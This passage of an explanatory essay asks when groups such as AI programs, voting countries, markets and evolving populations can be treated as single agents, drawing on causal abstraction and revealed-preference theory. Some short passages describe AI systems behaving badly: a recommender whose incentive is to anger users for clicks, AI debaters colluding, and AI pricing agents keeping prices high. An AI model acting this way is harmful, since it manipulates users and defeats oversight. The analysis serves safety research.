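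Without such a comparison, another change could hide the system's response, just as changing the ice and the cheese together hid the mouse's. The storm might also have led some drivers to work from home, which would empty the bridge regardless of what the traffic was minimising. Events also rarely separate a goal from a means to it. A damaged bridge can show that drivers respond to travel times, but not whether they care about the time itself or the fuel they burn while they wait.

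## Testing whether a group can be modelled as one agent

The adaptation test can wrongly count several agents with the same goal as one. The causal abstraction test of Jørgensen and colleagues is meant for groups. It counts a group as one agent if a simple model with a single decision-maker gives the same results as a detailed model of the members, even after someone changes the system from outside. Unlike List and Pettit's account of group agency, it doesn't require the group to have beliefs.

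### A simple model and a detailed one

If we add a litre of hot water to a bath, we can predict how warm the bath will be from the temperatures and volumes alone. Tracking every molecule would give the same answer with far more work. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one because the two agree under matching interventions.

Checking this requires two translations. One, τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, such as the motion of all the molecules into a temperature. The other, ω, does the same for interventions, so that adding trillions of fast molecules becomes adding a litre of hot water. The simple model is an abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

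P_detailed(τ(outcome); y) = P_simple(outcome; ω(y)).

Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention first and then running the simple model. The two models must also agree when nobody intervenes. As in the adaptation test, the interventions change mechanisms, such as how often the cheese is on the right.

For the simple model to contain an agent, something in it has to respond rationally to a utility function U. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use the standard of best response. A policy s is a best response to circumstances c if no other policy would give higher expected utility:

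s ∈ argmax over s′ of E[U; s′, c].

An agent must choose a best response in all circumstances, including ones that never arise. Since even a stone does this for a constant utility function, a non-trivial agent must also have a policy that differs between some two sets of circumstances:

P(action | observations; c) ≠ P(action | observations; c′).

This excludes the stone but not every empty goal. A mouse that learns new routes still counts as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function, so the observer should name an informative goal in advance.

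### A learner made of two parts

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to an actor-critic program, in which the actor follows the critic's predictions of reward. Suppose such a program recommends videos and gets a reward of 1 whenever the user clicks on the next link. A calm video leaves the user angry with probability 0.2, and a heated one with probability 0.7. Calm users click with probability 0.3 and angry users with probability 0.6.

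The critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)², so its best predictions are the true chances of a click:

calm video: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36

heated video: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51.

The actor shows the heated video because the critic predicts it will get more clicks, but neither part pursues clicks. If an engineer fixed the critic's predictions at 0.9 for the calm video and 0.1 for the heated one, the actor would show the calm video however few clicks it got. The critic is scored only on accuracy, so it would get a perfect score if users never clicked and it predicted that.

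The simple model has one agent that chooses whichever video brings more clicks. Like the detailed model, it shows the heated video. Now suppose angry users start to click with probability only 0.1. The chances of a click become 0.26 for the calm video and 0.16 for the heated one. In the detailed model, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches to the calm video, and the single agent in the simple model switches too. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for every setting of these four probabilities, so the actor and critic together count as one agent whose goal is reward.

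This solves a puzzle that, according to Kenton and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. A common way to find an agent's incentives is to check which variables lie on a path from its decision to its utility in a causal graph. If the critic is the only agent in the graph, the path runs from its prediction to its error without passing through the user's mood or the click, so the program seems to have no incentive to influence either. In the simple model, the path runs from the video to the user's mood to the click, so the incentive to make users angry is visible. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested the simple model, and Jørgensen and colleagues gave the argument for trusting it.

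The simple model leaves out the critic, so it can't predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic's predictions. It also assumes that the critic has finished learning. When angry users stop clicking, the actor will keep showing heated videos until the critic's predictions adjust. Predicting what the program will do in the first hour after such a change requires the detailed model.

### Five countries that vote on pollution

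The actor-critic model is exact, but most groups will match a single agent only approximately, if at all. Jørgensen and colleagues measured how good the match was in a simulation with 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where q is their own country's pollution and Q is the world's. Citizens therefore gained from their own country's pollution up to a point, and lost from the total. The interventions lowered a by different amounts for different citizens, as taxes or advocacy might.

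In the detailed model, votes settled where no citizen could gain by voting differently. In the simple model, each country was an agent with a utility function of the same form, but with its own constants A, B and D. The best response for a country is then

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q.

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in each country's A/B. They then tested the model on 500 new interventions, comparing it with a baseline prediction that pollution would stay at its usual level.

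The comparison covered three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, and payments give them a reason to be honest. The country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
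|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Each error is the average absolute error in a country's pollution, summed over the five countries.

The first result was guaranteed in principle, because adding up citizens' utilities gives another function of the same form, with A equal to the sum of the citizens' values of a, and likewise for B and D. Each country is therefore exactly an agent under this rule, and the error of 0.062 comes from estimating the translation. The result for median voting is more informative, because nothing in the set-up guaranteed it. But it may not be evidence of a goal distinct from every citizen's, since an observer might predict the country just as well by asking the person in the middle, as with the judges who can stand in a line.

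A smaller example shows why the random dictator rule is so hard to predict. Suppose a country has three citizens whose preferred levels of pollution are 1, 2 and 6, and a tax lowers each of these by 1. If the citizens differ only in a, and we ignore the harm from world pollution, the results are:

| Voting rule | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 3 | 2 |
| Median voting | 2 | 1 |
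| Random dictator | 1, 2 or 6 | 0, 1 or 5 |

Under the random dictator rule, the tax changes the outcome by 1, but the draw can change it by 5. Even a forecaster who knew everything except who would be drawn would be wrong by at least 1.67 on average. The simple model gives only one level for each set of preferences, so it can't reproduce this spread. It probably did worse than the baseline because the network was fitted to some of the random variation in its training examples as if the interventions had caused it.

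Although the country fails this test, it still pursues the goal of whoever has been drawn, and a model that included the draw could predict its behaviour. But it has no single goal that stays the same from draw to draw.

### When no part responds to change

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out a group agent without testing candidate goals one at a time. If every member's policy stays the same whatever else changes, the group is at most a trivial agent in the simple model. The result requires a strong abstraction, meaning that every possible intervention in the simple model matches one in the detailed model. It also requires that the simple model not merge different situations that the group responds to.

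A street of shops shows why the second condition matters. Every shop has an automatic awning that opens in rain and stays shut in snow, but the simple model records only whether a day is wet or dry. At first, nine wet days in ten are rainy, so the awnings open on 90% of wet days. If the climate changes and nine wet days in ten are snowy, they open on only 10%. In the model, the street's policy seems to have changed, although every awning still follows the same rule.

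Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help with AI safety via debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge who is right. The method could fail if the systems colluded, and a proof that they don't form a group agent would give some assurance against this.

The assurance would be weak if it depended on this result, because a fixed policy can be very capable. A chess program that doesn't learn never changes its rule for choosing moves, so by this definition it is not a non-trivial agent. But someone who assumes it plays to win will still predict its moves well. A group of programs with fixed code could satisfy the conditions and still do harm that an observer could have foreseen by ascribing a goal to the group.

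The answer also depends on which variables the investigator treats as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues leave this undefined, so the same system can seem to contain an agent or not depending on how the investigator writes the model. For example, if a sign in the maze tells the mouse where the cheese usually is, the investigator could treat the sign as something the mouse observes. The mouse's policy is then always "follow the sign" and never adapts. The objection also applies to the tests of Jørgensen and colleagues, which use mechanism variables too.

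### Short-term losses for a later gain

Watson (2023) proposes a different criterion in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*. A group is more of an agent than its members if the way they are organised lets them do what they normally do, but better, by giving up short-term gains for larger ones later.

Suppose two friends usually meet at the station, which gives each of them a utility of 1. Meeting in the park would give each of them 2, and missing each other gives each of them 0. If one friend goes to the park alone, their total utility falls from 2 to 0. If the other then follows, it rises to 4. Two people who only make the best response to each other's choices will keep meeting at the station. If something about their relationship reliably gets them to the park, the pair satisfies Watson's criterion.

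Watson describes a simulated network of self-interested agents that learned to reach better arrangements. At first, the agents tended to settle into arrangements far from the best available because their interests conflicted. Random shocks occasionally broke up these arrangements, and the agents settled again. Between shocks, each agent could pay more attention to some relationships than to others, as suited its own interests. Better arrangements tend to be reachable from more starting points, so networks like this settle into them more often, and the agents' habits gradually come to favour them. Eventually, the agents' total utility, measured by their original preferences, sometimes fell for a while and then rose above its earlier level, even though nobody had rewarded the network as a whole.

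A group can show the same pattern without learning anything. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024) describes lists of numbers that sort themselves without a central controller, because each number follows its own rule for when to move. When some positions were frozen, the lists sometimes became less sorted for a while to get around them, even though the numbers received no feedback. How much they did this depended on how many positions were frozen. This is a sign of agency by Watson's basic criterion. But the rules never change, so if the two conditions of the ruling-out result hold, the list is at most a trivial agent. Watson's fuller account reduces the disagreement because it also considers whether the parts acquired an organisation through experience.

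The two criteria also give different results for the actor-critic program. The program makes only one choice, so it has no short-term gain to give up, but it passes the causal abstraction test.

Watson's criterion has the advantage that the observer doesn't have to propose a goal for the group. But the observer still has to decide what the parts are and what each one wants, and Watson accepts that different choices can give different results. The criterion can also miss a kind of group that matters for safety. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "emergent collective agency" for populations of AI agents with capabilities or goals that no single agent has. If a group pursued such a goal at its members' expense, Watson's criterion would not detect it, because it measures success by the members' own goals. The causal abstraction test could detect it if the observer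 thought to propose that goal.

### What the result depends on

Whether the two friends count as one agent also depends on the standard of rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with the same structure, in which two agents share one utility function. If each makes the best response to the other, the detailed model has two stable outcomes, the station and the park. A single decision-maker would always choose the park, so the models predict different outcomes and the pair is not one agent. But if each friend chooses assuming that the other will make the best response, both models predict the park. Sharing a goal is therefore not enough to make a group one agent, and the actor-critic program shows that it isn't necessary either.

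So far, the evidence comes from toy models. The actor-critic example has one decision with two options, and Jørgensen and colleagues say they put simplicity before realism in the voting simulation. Both examples also describe systems that have settled. Real learning agents may never settle, because each keeps adjusting to the others, and their strategies can cycle in ways these models don't capture.

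A group can also pass the test with a goal that predicts no more than a simpler description does. For example, the 100 drivers unknowingly minimise a sum. A model of one agent that minimises this sum predicts the same number of cars on the bridge as a model of 100 separate drivers, whatever the speeds of the two routes. The traffic therefore counts as one agent, although the rule about switching to the quicker route predicts just as much. An observer should compare the one-agent model with a rival description as well as with the detailed model.

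The voting simulation lacked a strong rival. Its baseline assumed that interventions have no effect, which is easy to beat. And rearranging the formula for a country's best response gives

A/B = 2 × (q + (D/B) × Q),

so for any levels of pollution, there are values of A/B that produce them. The network could therefore have made the country model fit almost anything. Its success on new interventions shows that it learned how citizens' preferences affect pollution, but a network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done equally well. Only under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule could the researchers compare the estimated goals with the true ones, and there the estimates were close.

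A fitted translation can mislead badly, as research on the inside of neural networks shows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. The researchers also tested language models with random, untrained weights on a task that involves working out who received something in a sentence. The models could not do the task, but with a flexible enough translation they matched the algorithm for it under 100% of interventions.

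Restricting the translation only partly solves the problem. Suppose one pattern of activity in a language model records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and an unrelated pattern controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A translation can link the two, so that the model seems to use plural verbs for women. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports spurious links of this kind in real models, even with simple linear translations, and concludes that matching under interventions is necessary but not sufficient.

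These results are about networks, but the danger is similar for groups, because Jørgensen and colleagues put few restrictions on the translation and leave any others to the investigator. In the voting simulation, one reasonable restriction would be to let each country's goal depend only on its own citizens' preferences. The country model would then have to predict how each country reacts to the others. Another safeguard is to test the model on a different kind of intervention from those used to fit it. The 500 test interventions came from the same distribution as the 1,000 training ones, and all of them changed how much citizens gained from their own country's pollution. A harder test would change how much citizens minded the world's total pollution.

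## Applying the tests to a market

Economists have proved that, under textbook conditions, a market without a planner reaches the outcome that a planner with a certain goal would choose. This proof is a much stronger reason to ascribe a goal to a market than everyday talk about what the market wants.

### What a competitive market maximises

In a competitive equilibrium, all consumers buy what they like best within their budgets, firms maximise profit, and supply meets demand for every good. *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Negishi, 1960) proved that such an outcome maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities, given the available resources and technology. Each consumer's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, which is how much an extra dollar would add to their utility.

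An extra dollar usually matters less to rich people, so the sum gives them more weight. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a note on the paper, calls the sum "the market's social welfare function". *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) likens the weights to "one dollar, one vote". In Lang's simulations of climate policy, giving everyone equal weight instead raised the best worldwide carbon price for 2025 by about 15%.

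Goeree (2022), in *The Economy's Potential*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. With tea and coffee as the goods, two people own three kilos of each between them, and their utilities are

tea drinker: 2 ln(tea) + ln(coffee)

coffee drinker: ln(tea) + 2 ln(coffee).

Here each person's weight equals their share of total income. The table shows what happens when the tea drinker starts with more.

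| Tea drinker starts with | Tea drinker's weight | Tea drinker ends with | Price of tea ÷ price of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kilos of each | 1/2 | 2 kilos of tea, 1 of coffee | 1 |
| 2 kilos of each | 2/3 | 2.4 kilos of tea, 1.5 of coffee | 1.25 |

Each person's tastes are the same in both rows, but the market maximises a different weighted sum in each. The weights shift because what people own determines their income, and their income determines how much an extra dollar is worth to them. Prices can also shift the weights. When tea becomes more expensive, someone who owns mostly tea becomes richer, so their weight in the sum increases.

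This makes it hard to name the market's goal in advance. Negishi's proof starts from arbitrary weights and finds the best outcome for them. It then raises the weight of anyone who would have money left over and lowers the weight of anyone who would overspend. Negishi proved that some set of weights needs no adjustment, but there may be more than one. In another of Goeree's examples, two people could end up in any of three equilibria, in which the first person's weight is about 0.09, 0.5 or 0.91. An observer who knew both people's tastes and possessions still couldn't tell which of the three weighted sums the market would maximise.

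If the observer may choose the weights afterwards, the claim means only that nobody could gain without someone else losing, as it does for an efficient couple.

### One imaginary buyer

The weights stay the same in a special case described by Eisenberg (1958), in *Aggregation of Utility Functions*. Suppose that each consumer has a fixed income and homothetic tastes, meaning that with twice the money they would buy twice as much of everything. Then, whatever the prices, total demand is what a single buyer with everyone's income would choose. This imaginary buyer is a representative consumer. The market also maximises

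b₁ ln u₁ + b₂ ln u₂ + …,

where each b is a consumer's share of total income and each u is their utility, scaled so that it doubles when they have twice as much of everything. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) gives a modern statement of this result. An observer who knows the incomes and tastes can therefore write down the market's goal before anyone trades.

The representative consumer's tastes depend on who has the money. The tea drinker spends two-thirds of any income on tea and the coffee drinker one-third, so with equal incomes their representative spends half. If the tea drinker has two-thirds of the income, the representative spends

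2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9,

or about 56%, on tea. A stricter definition, by the economist William Gorman, requires tastes that don't depend on the distribution of income. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, conclude that a representative consumer of this kind almost never exists.

Fixed income shares are also unusual, because a baker earns more when bread is expensive and a rice farmer earns more when rice is. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (Toda and Walsh, 2024) describes an exception in which each person owns the same proportion of every good, for example 2% of all the bread and 2% of all the rice. A change in prices then doesn't change anyone's share of total income.

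### The consistency test

Without homothetic tastes, a market can be inconsistent even if every buyer is consistent and has a fixed income. Suppose two shoppers have $12 each. One mainly eats rice and the other mainly eats bread.

| | Rice $2 a kilo, bread $1 a loaf | Rice $1 a kilo, bread $2 a loaf |
|---|---|---|
| Rice eater buys | 5.5 kilos, 1 loaf | 6 kilos, 3 loaves |
| Bread eater buys | 3 kilos, 6 loaves | 1 kilo, 5.5 loaves |
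| Total | 8.5 kilos, 7 loaves | 7 kilos, 8.5 loaves |
| Cost of this total | $24 | $24 |
| Cost of the other total at these prices | $22.50 | $22.50 |

When rice is cheap, the rice eater reveals a preference for the basket with more bread, because they buy it when they could buy their other basket for $7.50. They never contradict that preference, because when rice is expensive the basket with more bread would cost $15, which they can't afford. The bread eater is consistent for the same reason, with the goods reversed.

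The totals violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because at each set of prices the two shoppers together could have afforded the other total. Together they buy less rice when rice is cheaper. Anyone who had fitted a representative consumer to the first column would have ruled out the second, even though Afriat's index is 22.5/24, or about 0.94, which looks close to consistent.

This happens because each shopper has a staple. When rice is expensive, the rice eater spends almost everything on it, and when it gets cheaper, they use the savings to buy bread. Someone with homothetic tastes would never buy less rice per loaf of bread when rice became relatively cheaper.

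The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that such behaviour is not a quirk of one example. It concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, showed that, over some range of prices, the excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial. Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu strengthened the result in 1974. In Debreu's version, the excess demand of a market must have three properties:

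- It changes smoothly with prices, without jumps.
- Its total value is zero, because people spend exactly what their possessions are worth.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Any function with these properties is the excess demand of some group of ordinary consumers, at all prices above a minimum that we can set as low as we like. The group needs no more members than there are goods. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) explains that economists had long asked whether maximising a utility function could explain an individual's demand, and that the theorem extended this question to whole markets. Maximising a utility function need not explain a market's demand, even if it explains the demand of every consumer in that market.

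*Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (Castro and Gothen, 2025) shows that the theorem doesn't extend in the obvious way to prices near zero. As a good becomes almost free, demand for it must grow without limit, while demand for everything else stays bounded. Toda and Walsh add that the theorem doesn't cover economies with restrictions on the shape of people's utility functions, on how people's tastes relate to their possessions, or on the number of goods or people. Most importantly, the theorem describes what a market could do, and real markets may be much more regular.

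Even regular demand is weak evidence of a goal. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, reports a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which total demand is regular because people's tastes differ widely. The result holds even if nobody maximises anything, as long as everyone keeps to their budget. So a market can pass the consistency test even if no buyer has a stable goal, and failing it doesn't rule out that every buyer has one.

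### The causal abstraction test

A representative consumer is a simple model with one decision-maker, so we can also apply the causal abstraction test to it. Under Eisenberg's conditions, it matches the detailed model exactly for every change in prices. It stops matching when income moves from one person to another, as the tea drinker's example shows.

Kirman argues that this makes representative consumers unreliable for judging policy, since many policies are meant to affect some people more than others. One of his examples is a rule about how much investors may borrow to buy shares, which binds only some of them. An economist can construct a representative investor for the market before the rule and another for the market after it, but the two differ, so using the first to predict the rule's effect gives the wrong answer.

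Even a representative consumer whose choices always match the market's can have preferences that nobody shares. Kirman describes a numerical example by Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers the first of two situations, while both people it represents prefer the second. A forecaster could still use such a model to predict purchases, but not to work out what would be good for the buyers.

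Kirman also objects that modeling a crowd as one person can create puzzles. Given how income varies in the United States, spending varies much less than a model with one consumer implies. Economists proposed increasingly complicated accounts of how this consumer might think. Kirman cites a simpler explanation by Richard Clarida, in which people save for retirement and differ only in age. An, Chang and Kim found a similar problem when they simulated an economy of varied households (*Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, 2008). To explain that economy's total employment, spending and wages as the choices of a single household, they had to give the household strange or unstable preferences. Economists often get the same result with real American data.

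Many economists still use representative agents, partly because of an argument Robert Lucas made in 1976. Patterns in past data may break down when a government changes its policy, because people adapt, so a model should start from tastes that stay the same. A representative consumer is the easiest way to do this. Another defence, which Kirman discusses, is that the economy is always close to equilibrium, so one individual is a convenient fiction for describing its overall course. Kirman replies that this assumes the economy returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, which the underlying theory doesn't guarantee.

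Other defences are more technical. Toda and Walsh quote Timothy Kehoe's observation that applied economists seem to regard multiple equilibria as pathological, and their survey lists many common assumptions that guarantee a single equilibrium. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev look for a middle ground by letting the representative agent's tastes depend on the distribution of income. Attempts to avoid this dependence have had little success. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that a representative agent can inherit the structure of a population's preferences only under strong restrictions, such as utility that rises linearly with what people receive.

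The middle ground is reasonable, but accepting it means conceding Kirman's main point about policy. Under Lucas's argument, tastes must stay the same when policy changes. If a representative's tastes depend on income shares, they change whenever a policy shifts those shares. A market therefore passes the causal abstraction test for changes that don't affect income shares, provided that tastes are homothetic, and usually fails it for other changes.

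### Hayek's order without a purpose

The economist Friedrich Hayek denied that a market has any goal of its own. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he contrasted it with organisations such as households and firms, which rank their aims and allocate resources accordingly. A market has no such ranking. It allows people with different and even conflicting aims to help one another without agreeing on those aims. For example, a paper mill can supply both a church and a publisher of atheist pamphlets.

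Negishi's theorem is compatible with Hayek's view, even though it provides a single scale on which the market's outcome ranks highest. That scale is a weighted sum of the participants' utilities, so it represents only their aims, and the weights result from who owns what. Nothing in the market encodes the sum or uses it to compare outcomes. Hayek's view is therefore a good objection to the literal reading of "the market wants", but it doesn't settle the predictive reading.

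Hayek also explained how a market can respond sensibly without a goal. In an essay from 1945, he imagined that tin becomes scarce, either because a mine has closed or because someone has found a new use for it. People who use tin don't need to know which, and hardly anyone does. The price rises, so they use less, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, until the whole market has adjusted.

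### The prediction test on a closed oil route

The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel caused a real supply shock. Before the war, ships carried roughly 15 million barrels of oil a day through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, according to ABC News' *Mideast oil producers step up plans to bypass the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Bousso (2026), in *Post-War Gulf Faces Push for Alternative Export Routes*, reports that Iran's blockade stranded a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas supplies and forced producers to shut down about 11 million barrels a day of oil production. Saudi Arabia was better placed than most producers because it had a pipeline to the Red Sea.

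Suppose an observer proposes that the oil market's goal is to get as much oil as possible to buyers who value it more than it costs to deliver. The rival description is that each exporter uses whichever open route brings it the most profit. Both descriptions predict that oil will move to the pipeline and that producers with no other route will shut down their wells. Rerouting is therefore not evidence for the first description over the second.

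When exporters compete under textbook conditions, the two descriptions will always agree about cases like this. They come apart when someone has the power to hold oil back. Suppose the only way out is a pipeline that can carry 7 million barrels a day, and buyers will pay 100 − 10q dollars a barrel if q million barrels arrive. Ignoring costs, competing exporters would fill the pipeline and sell at $30. The supposed market goal also predicts 7 million barrels. But a single exporter that controlled the pipeline would compare

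filling it: 7 × $30 = $210 million a day

sending less: 5 × $50 = $250 million a day,

and send only 5 million. A cartel, or a group of AI pricing agents that had learned to keep prices high, would have the same reason to hold back.

The two descriptions also differ in how well they fit the blockade itself. Bousso reports that Iran kept exporting its own oil while blocking everyone else's, until the US Navy blockaded Iranian shipping too. If Iran counts as part of the oil market, one of the market's largest participants was working against the supposed goal. The supply-and-demand description wouldn't have predicted a military decision either, but it doesn't imply that exporters will help one another's oil get through.

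Ascribing the goal to the market predicts its behavior better than chance, but no better than the rival explanation does. Where the two predictions differ, the one based on the goal is less accurate.

### The adaptation test on the same route

The situation reversed in September 2026. Al-Monitor's *Saudi running out of oil export options as Iran, allies choke routes* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia shut its pipeline, which could carry up to 7 million barrels a day, after attacks on its oil facilities. The country then went back to sending more oil through the strait, according to gCaptain's *Saudis Pivot to Send More Oil Via Hormuz After Pipeline Shut* (2026). Ships could still get through, although Hilotin (2026), in *Defying war fears, Gulf oil producers keep massive crude flows moving*, credits this to military escorts and rerouted tankers.

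Saudi Arabia changed its route when the effects of using each route changed, so it passes the adaptation test for the goal of selling its oil. An exporter with a fixed habit of avoiding the strait would not have gone back to it. But Saudi Arabia is a single state exporter with officials who compare and choose routes, so its behaviour is evidence of a goal in one participant, not in the market.

If exporters gave up profit so that more of one another's oil could be exported, that would be evidence that the market has a goal. For example, a country with a working pipeline might carry a neighbour's oil in place of its own because the neighbour's buyers needed it more. If it did so only for a higher fee, supply and demand would explain it.

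The slower response is no better as evidence of a market goal. According to ABC News, producers stepped up plans to bypass the strait after the blockade. If the market had the goal of securing supplies, it would have had a reason to build these routes earlier. Bousso says that experts had assumed a blockade would never happen. An observer could reconcile the delay with the goal by ascribing this false belief to the market, but the same belief among the producers explains the delay without any market goal.

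The war is also an imperfect natural experiment, because it shut refineries and gas facilities as well as the sea route, and there is no comparable region without a war to set against the Gulf. Observers can see that exporters adapt, but can't measure precisely how much of the change in oil flows came from the closed route. The participants pass the adaptation test, and nothing suggests that the market has a goal beyond theirs.

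### Whether "the market wants" adds anything

Treating a market as an optimizer is useful for one purpose, computing its competitive equilibrium. Lang explains that climate economists use Negishi's weighted sum because maximising it is a convenient way to do this. Eisenberg pointed out that, under his conditions, standard methods for maximising a function could also find the equilibrium. A forecaster can then solve one problem instead of balancing every budget and every market separately. This saves work, which meets half of the standard for a legitimate ascription.

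The predictions must also still hold after conditions change. They do if income shares are fixed and tastes are homothetic. But the closure of the strait cost Gulf countries export revenue, and any rise in the price of oil would have made exporters elsewhere richer. To update the weights, a forecaster would need the new incomes, which depend on the very prices the forecaster was trying to predict.

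Everyday claims about what the market wants get even less support from these theorems. Negishi's sum includes the utilities of workers as well as employers, so it gives no reason to think that the market wants cheap labour. The claim that the market wants oil to get through means only that someone can make money by carrying it to where the price is higher. The price explanation also predicts that the oil will stop flowing when carrying a barrel costs more than the difference in price.

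## Applying the tests to natural selection

Natural selection, like a market, has no part that chooses for the whole. Organisms vary, and the traits of those that leave more offspring become more common. Biologists have long looked for a quantity that this process maximises, much as economists did for markets.

### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of ascribing agency that are easy to confuse. One treats an evolved organism as an agent, as when a biologist says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from plant-eating animals. The other treats natural selection itself as an agent that looks for good designs. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha considers it well grounded to treat organisms as agents, but thinks that treating selection as one often leads to confusion.

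Biologists ascribe goals even to organisms that have no plans. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist might explain that they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a bee doesn't really want anything. The "goal" is the reason the behaviour evolved, not what triggers it. Gardner (2019) defends this way of talking because people solve many logical problems more easily when they involve agents with goals, so biologists who think this way are more likely to notice patterns and anticipate effects. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, add that such explanations can be shorter and need less computation than a step-by-step account.

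But predictions based on such a goal can fail when conditions change. Some plankton move up and down in the water every day. Okasha suggests that they probably evolved to do this because it helps them avoid predators, but they respond mainly to light. In a tank with a lamp and no predators, the goal of avoiding predators would give them no reason to move, yet they would still follow the light. Their descendants might lose the habit after many generations, so predictions based on the goal are better if the observer counts selection as part of the system, as with the thermostat's designers.

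### Unity of purpose

Okasha argues that an organism must have what he calls unity of purpose to be treated as an agent. Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness (roughly, how many offspring it leaves). The condition comes from the human case. If someone's goals conflict too much, or their actions keep working against their goals, we can no longer say what they are trying to do.

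A gene that spreads while harming its carrier breaks this unity. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that prevent them from making sperm with a Y chromosome. These males have far fewer working sperm than normal males, but all of those sperm carry that X chromosome. The fly's mating behaviour helps it reproduce, but its sperm production helps the X chromosome spread. A biologist who assumed that every trait helped the fly to reproduce would not understand why it makes so few working sperm.

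Parasites can have a similar effect. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The rest of the time, the ant forages normally.

Wilson objects that people have plenty of conflicting goals and we still treat them as agents. If unity comes in degrees, it is unclear how much conflict rules out an ascription. This is a fair criticism of the condition as a strict threshold, but an observer making a particular prediction doesn't need a threshold. The goal of reproducing predicts how the fly courts but not its sperm, so the observer can use that goal to predict the traits on which the fly's genes have the same interests. Okasha thinks this covers most traits, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes.

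### The Price equation

An equation published by George Price in 1970 shows how a harmful gene can spread. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, gives it in this form:

change in p̄ = [Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)] / w̄.

- p is the share of an organism's copies of a gene that are the variant of interest. It is 0, ½ or 1 in an organism with two copies, and p̄ is its average over the population.
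- w is the organism's number of offspring, and w̄ is the average number.
- Cov(w, p) is the covariance between the two. It is positive if organisms with more of the variant leave more offspring, and negative if they leave fewer.
- Δp is the difference between the organism's own share of the variant and the share among the copies it passes on. E(w × Δp) is the average of this difference over all organisms, after multiplying each one's by its number of offspring.

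Under fair inheritance, an organism with one copy of the variant passes it on half the time, so Δp is zero on average. A variant that destroys rival sperm is unfair. Suppose, in a simplified case, that half the animals in a population have one copy of such a variant and half have none. Carriers have three offspring each and pass the variant to all of them, while the others have four. Then w̄ is 3.5, p̄ is 0.25, and

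Cov(w, p) = 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 − 3.5 × 0.25 = −0.125

E(w × Δp) = 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.75

change in p̄ = (−0.125 + 0.75) / 3.5 ≈ 0.18.

The variant's share rises from 25% to about 43% in one generation, even though carriers leave fewer offspring. The covariance term measures the effect of this reduced reproduction, and the other term measures the unfair inheritance that outweighs it. The equation doesn't refer to a goal, so it can serve as the device description that a proposed goal has to improve on.

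### Fisher's theorem

The best-known argument that selection itself maximises something rests on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The theorem equates the rate of increase in a population's average fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much organisms differ in fitness because of the average effects of their genes. The average effect of a gene variant is roughly how much an organism's fitness would change, on average, if it had one more copy of the variant.

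A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that average fitness never falls. The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured a population climbing a hill towards a peak of fitness, and early readers thought Fisher had proved something similar. But biologists, including Fisher, knew of cases where average fitness falls.

Price (1972) resolved the contradiction by dividing the change in average fitness into two components, one due to natural selection and one due to the environment. The theorem concerns only the component that Price attributed to selection. For a population with separate generations, Birch writes it as

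partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / average fitness.

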